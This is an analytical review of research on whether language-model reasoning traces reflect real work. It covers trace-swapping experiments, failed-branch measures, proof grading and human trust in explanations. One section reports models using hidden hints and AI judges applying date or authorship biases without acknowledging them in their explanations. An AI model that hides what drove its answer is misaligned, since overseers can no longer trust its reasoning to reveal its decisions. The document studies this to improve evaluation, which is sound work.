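Long traces often contain what a careful person would write, such as a test of a small case, a check of an earlier result or a decision to drop an approach that isn't working. Some researchers see these passages as a record of the work that hard problems require. Others think the passages mostly imitate how people write while thinking, and that reading them as thought is misleading.

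### The case that traces record real work

A solver rarely knows in advance which approach to a hard problem will succeed, so an accurate record of the work should contain failures and corrections. Experiments on the content of traces support this view. Wang and Reid found that replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy, and that real reasoning helped more than padding. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that models generate hypotheses more often on harder maths problems and in longer traces.

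Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined what happens after a model makes a mistake. They had GPT-4o label errors and behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 small models, some trained to reason and some not. When GPT-4o found at least one error in a response to a MATH problem, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the others. Responses with an error were right 39 percentage points more often when they also contained a self-correction.

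They also sampled eight attempts at each of 250 MATH problems from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, attempts with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than attempts without one. A self-correction usually follows a mistake, so one would expect these attempts to do worse if the corrections were only for show. However, GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled each response, so it may have been more likely to call a revision a correction when the final answer was right.

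The advantage also depends on the task. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered from errors more often than the reasoning models (24.5% against 11.1%) and had higher accuracy overall. Nyandwi and colleagues think this test rewards recognising the form of an argument quickly.

### The case that traces imitate thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that models do better when they write intermediate text, but deny that a reader can treat this text as a series of logical steps to the answer. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they would produce plausible working whether or not it reflected how they reached their answers. RL usually scores only the answer, so a right answer reached through bad steps gets the same reward as one reached through good steps. Because the traces are so long, people tend to read parts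 of them, notice familiar phrases and assume that the rest is sound.

They suggest that the text may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. Such an addition wouldn't need to mean anything to a person. They also point out that insisting on readable traces can reduce accuracy, as happened when DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese, was retrained on curated English traces.

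Their argument about "aha" moments is weaker. They say that "aha" can't mark a sudden realisation, because the model has no internal state that could change and each step differs from the last only by one added token. But a transformer reuses its processing of all the earlier text, and a single token such as "not" can change everything that follows. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments on simple calculations, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down, so in those cases, at least, the written steps matched the computation.

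#### Training on the wrong traces

The strongest evidence for the imitation view comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They used the same kind of small maze-solving model as Palod and colleagues, trained on records of the A\* search algorithm. A program can check every operation in such a record, which nobody can do for a trace in ordinary language. For some models, they swapped the records between mazes, so each maze came with the right path but another maze's search record.

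| Type of maze and training traces | Right paths before RL | Right paths after RL | Valid traces among right paths, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, matching traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97%, 98% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Loops allowed, matching traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81%, 43% |
| Loops allowed, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes and their paths, without traces, solved only 10%. So traces can greatly improve accuracy even when they have nothing to do with the problem. They may help partly for the same reason filler text does.

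This doesn't show that a model trained on matching traces ignores their content. In loop-free mazes, about 97% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The standard for validity was strict, since every operation had to be correct and the trace had to lead to the same path as the answer. In a separate test on harder mazes, only 52% of correct paths had valid traces, but those traces should have had more than 800 operations each. If errors were independent, this would be about one error in every 1,300 operations.

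The effect of RL is harder to reconcile with the view that traces record the work behind an answer. When the mazes could contain loops, RL raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model's reasoning was improving. The models were small and trained only on mazes, but Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on both matching and swapped traces.

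The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the text of a trace can help a model reach an answer without reliably showing a reader whether the reasoning was sound. The practical question is whether anything in a trace helps a reader tell good reasoning from bad.

### Abandoned branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for such signs in the traces of ten reasoning models. They collected 16 attempts at each of 300 competition maths problems and 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the ones that belonged to abandoned lines of attack. The failed-step fraction is then

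$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

so a trace with 40 steps, 10 of them in a dead end, has a fraction of 25%.

When Feng and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, longer traces were less accurate for most models. Traces with a larger share of text reviewing earlier work were usually less accurate too, although the opposite was true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on maths. The failed-step fraction was more consistently linked to accuracy than either measure, with a higher fraction going with more errors in all ten models and on both sets of questions.

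The fraction of a trace spent on dead ends also worked better than length for choosing among answers. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% compared with picking at random. Picking the shortest attempt usually helped less, and for gpt-oss-120b it didn't help. They describe this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished attempts doesn't change any of them, so the method would work just as well if misunderstanding a problem caused both the dead ends and the wrong answer.

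#### Removing the failed branches

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues did change the traces. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers and cut each one off after an abandoned branch. The model then continued from that point eight times with the branch still there, eight times with it removed, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer in each case.

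| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias a model's reasoning after the model has moved on. In three of the four cases, replacing the branch with a summary gave most of the same benefit, so the model could keep a note of what it had tried with little loss of accuracy.

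The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers used only traces that had ended in wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success before it tries a certain branch. Afterwards its chance is 60% in half of cases and 20% in the other half, so the branch does no harm on average. Two-thirds of the traces that end wrongly will come from the worse half. Those traces will succeed 33% of the time if restarted after the branch and 40% of the time if restarted before it, so removing a branch that is harmless on average seems to add about 7 points. Repeating the experiment with a random sample of all traces, right and wrong, would avoid this bias.

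The failed-step fraction measures how smoothly an attempt went. This is useful for predicting errors, but a low fraction doesn't make a trace rigorous, because its steps may still be invalid. The fraction is zero when a model happens to choose the right approach first, and also when it makes a mistake in its second step and never notices. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace can end in a wrong answer without a single step marked as failed.

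### The behaviours that training adds

The main result of Nyandwi and colleagues is less favourable to long traces than their findings on recovery. They compared how often nine behaviours appeared in ordinary and reasoning models, and how accuracy differed when each behaviour was present. Three behaviours became much more common with reasoning training:

| Behaviour | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | Accuracy when present minus accuracy when absent, in points |
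|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 3–15% | 21–55% | +12 |
| Testing hypotheses | 4–18% | 22–52% | +1 |
| Expressing doubt | 4–28% | 25–85% | −14 |

The last column covers text models only, but models that also process images gave similar results. The behaviours that make a trace look most thoughtful were weak predictors of whether the answer was right. Answers were less accurate when the trace expressed doubt, partly because doubt is more common on hard questions. Across repeated attempts at the same question, doubt made almost no difference to the reasoning model's accuracy.

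Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the strongest links to accuracy of any behaviour, but training didn't make it more common. Text models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged their confidence appropriate and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. The gap is so large that GPT-4o's label may mostly reflect whether the answer was right. A confident response with a wrong answer looks overconfident to a judge that has seen the correct answer. Agreement between different AI judges wouldn't reveal this bias if they had all seen the correct answer. The results for expressing doubt are more trustworthy, because a judge can recognise a phrase like "I'm not sure" without knowing the answer.

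The extra behaviours can appear before any RL. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate examples. The reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, and the ordinary version in 1.0%. This fits Kambhampati and colleagues' view that models learn the appearance of deliberation by imitation. A habit learned this way can still be useful, though, and self-correction in the reasoning version was associated with 16 points higher accuracy.

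#### When models backtrack

Whether backtracking is a good sign seems to depend on when and how often it happens. *The Shape of Overthinking* examined 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning switched off, scored each line for how strongly it retracted earlier work. On AIME 2024, nearly 80% of correct traces contained at least one moderate or severe retraction. Backtracking also tended to start earlier in correct traces, at about 2,500 words compared with 3,500 in wrong ones.

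The wrong traces kept backtracking. The study counted retractions within 500 words of each other as one burst. Correct traces averaged about 1.2 bursts of two or more retractions, and wrong traces averaged almost four. In the last twentieth of a trace, retractions made up less than 2% of lines when the answer was right and nearly 10% when it was wrong. A model that finds and fixes a mistake early may be reasoning well, but one that is still making retractions at the end has probably not solved the problem.

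These comparisons pool all the problems in each contest, so differences in difficulty explain part of the gap. The pattern may still be useful for stopping early. For limits between 2,000 and 8,000 words, a stopping rule based on bursts, which uses only the text written so far, did better than stopping at a fixed length.

### Traces that omit what decided the answer

A trace can consist of valid steps and still leave out what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had probably influenced the answer, and the researchers could check whether the trace mentioned the hint. The models often used hints without mentioning them. Kambhampati and colleagues take people's surprise at this result as a sign of how readily researchers assume that a trace explains its answer.

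*The Silent Judge* (2025) took a similar approach to testing AI models that compare pieces of writing. The researchers labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On a set of creative writing, the swap moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% in favour of whichever text had the newer date, and Gemini's by 4%. Labels that attributed a text to a human or an AI shifted verdicts by up to 22%. The study describes these biases as unacknowledged because the models' explanations gave other reasons for the verdicts.

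Such tests are harder for outsiders to run on the newest commercial models, because the summary they see may leave out a hint mentioned in the hidden trace.

### Grading whole proofs

Grading a proof tests rigour more directly than checking a final answer, because the steps themselves have to be right. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each, and graders deduct points for gaps in the argument.

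*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 contest. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. The official graders gave four of its proofs full marks and the other two one point each. The system had checked all six with a panel of AI verifiers, and both this panel and a separate jury of AI models had credited the two failed proofs. The paper attributes this to a blind spot that the models share. The system generated about 707 million tokens to find its six proofs, but this much reasoning and checking didn't prevent it from submitting two bad ones.

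Other models did better on the same problems. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied an even stricter standard, giving seven points for a complete proof and none if any essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest, while weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 runs. A frontier model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The software that ran the models also affected their scores. The same GLM 5.2 model scored 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

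#### How reliable AI graders are

Expert grading is expensive, so many researchers use AI graders, but these are least reliable where rigour matters most. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models on 48 solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, made by inserting subtle errors into correct proofs. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

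*RefGrader* (2025) found that a model grading in a single pass tends to give too many points to weak and partly correct proofs. AI graders are more dependable for comparing models, because some of their errors cancel out over many proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average grades that an automatic grader gave to 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The study still recommends that people check individual proofs. Contests can sometimes grade the proofs officially instead. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, reports that the organisers of the Putnam, an American university competition, accepted AI proofs for official grading.

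#### Formal proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs without relying on a grader's judgement. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of the proof's length or tone. Ospanov and colleagues describe this as an objective alternative to grading ordinary prose. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove, because the kernel also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

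The check applies to the proof, not to the trace that led to it. A model could write 100,000 tokens of confused reasoning, including several false claims, and end with a proof that Lean accepts. That proof would still be fully rigorous. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend basing trust on checks of the solution itself, and where a formal check is available, a user has little reason to rely on the trace.

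#### Proof length and success

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared the length of written proofs with their correctness, whereas researchers have mostly compared trace length with final answers. Successful proofs were generally short, partly because smaller problems were easier. But for several strong models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, correct proofs were longer on average than their proofs overall. On the 17 problems that a group of strong models all solved, average lengths ranged only from 8.4 to 9.4 steps, and most of the models found proofs of the same length. Proof length therefore seems to depend mainly on the problem once a model can solve it.

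These figures are for finished proofs. A model can write a very long trace and then a ten-step proof, so the figures provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning produces more rigorous work. Researchers could test this by having one model attempt each problem many times, having experts grade the proofs, and comparing the grades with the lengths of the traces.

### Whether longer explanations are more convincing

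If people trust longer explanations more, a long trace could seem rigorous even when it isn't. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length affects trust in a study of 179 people. Participants read a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of the model's confidence, then estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

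People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none (guessing would give 50%). The explanations came from older models and were much shorter than modern reasoning traces, so a trace could affect readers differently.

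*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. When the AI was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, participants got 17.2% of questions right, a lower share than when it gave no explanation.

#### Showing people a raw trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used real traces from DeepSeek-R1. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw one kind of explanation or none:

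| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table shows that seeing the trace made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. It therefore doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, which Kambhampati and colleagues cite as evidence that traces create false trust. With 25 people in each group, the difference for wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 points lower to 14 points higher, so the study neither shows a harmful effect nor rules one out.

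Participants who rated a trace as helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, although half of the answers were wrong. The experiment didn't vary trace length, but other research suggests that long traces don't necessarily impress readers. Kambhampati and colleagues describe studies in which people rated R1's long, meandering traces as the hardest to interpret, even though those traces were the best for training other models.

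#### AI judges

Evidence on whether AI judges prefer longer answers is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models choose between pairs of general chat answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. They say research from 2023 had found a substantial preference for longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the preference more directly by padding answers. On a scale where 0 means no preference, Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the researchers cut off one of the answers, all the models usually chose the complete one.

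The padding experiment is the better test of whether length alone matters, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also be better or worse in other ways. Preferences about length evidently differ between judge models, so anyone using an AI judge should test it first. Neither study used proofs, where a bias towards length could lead a judge to mistake a detailed argument for a rigorous one. Researchers could test this by lengthening Ospanov and colleagues' flawed solutions without fixing the errors and seeing whether the grades go up.
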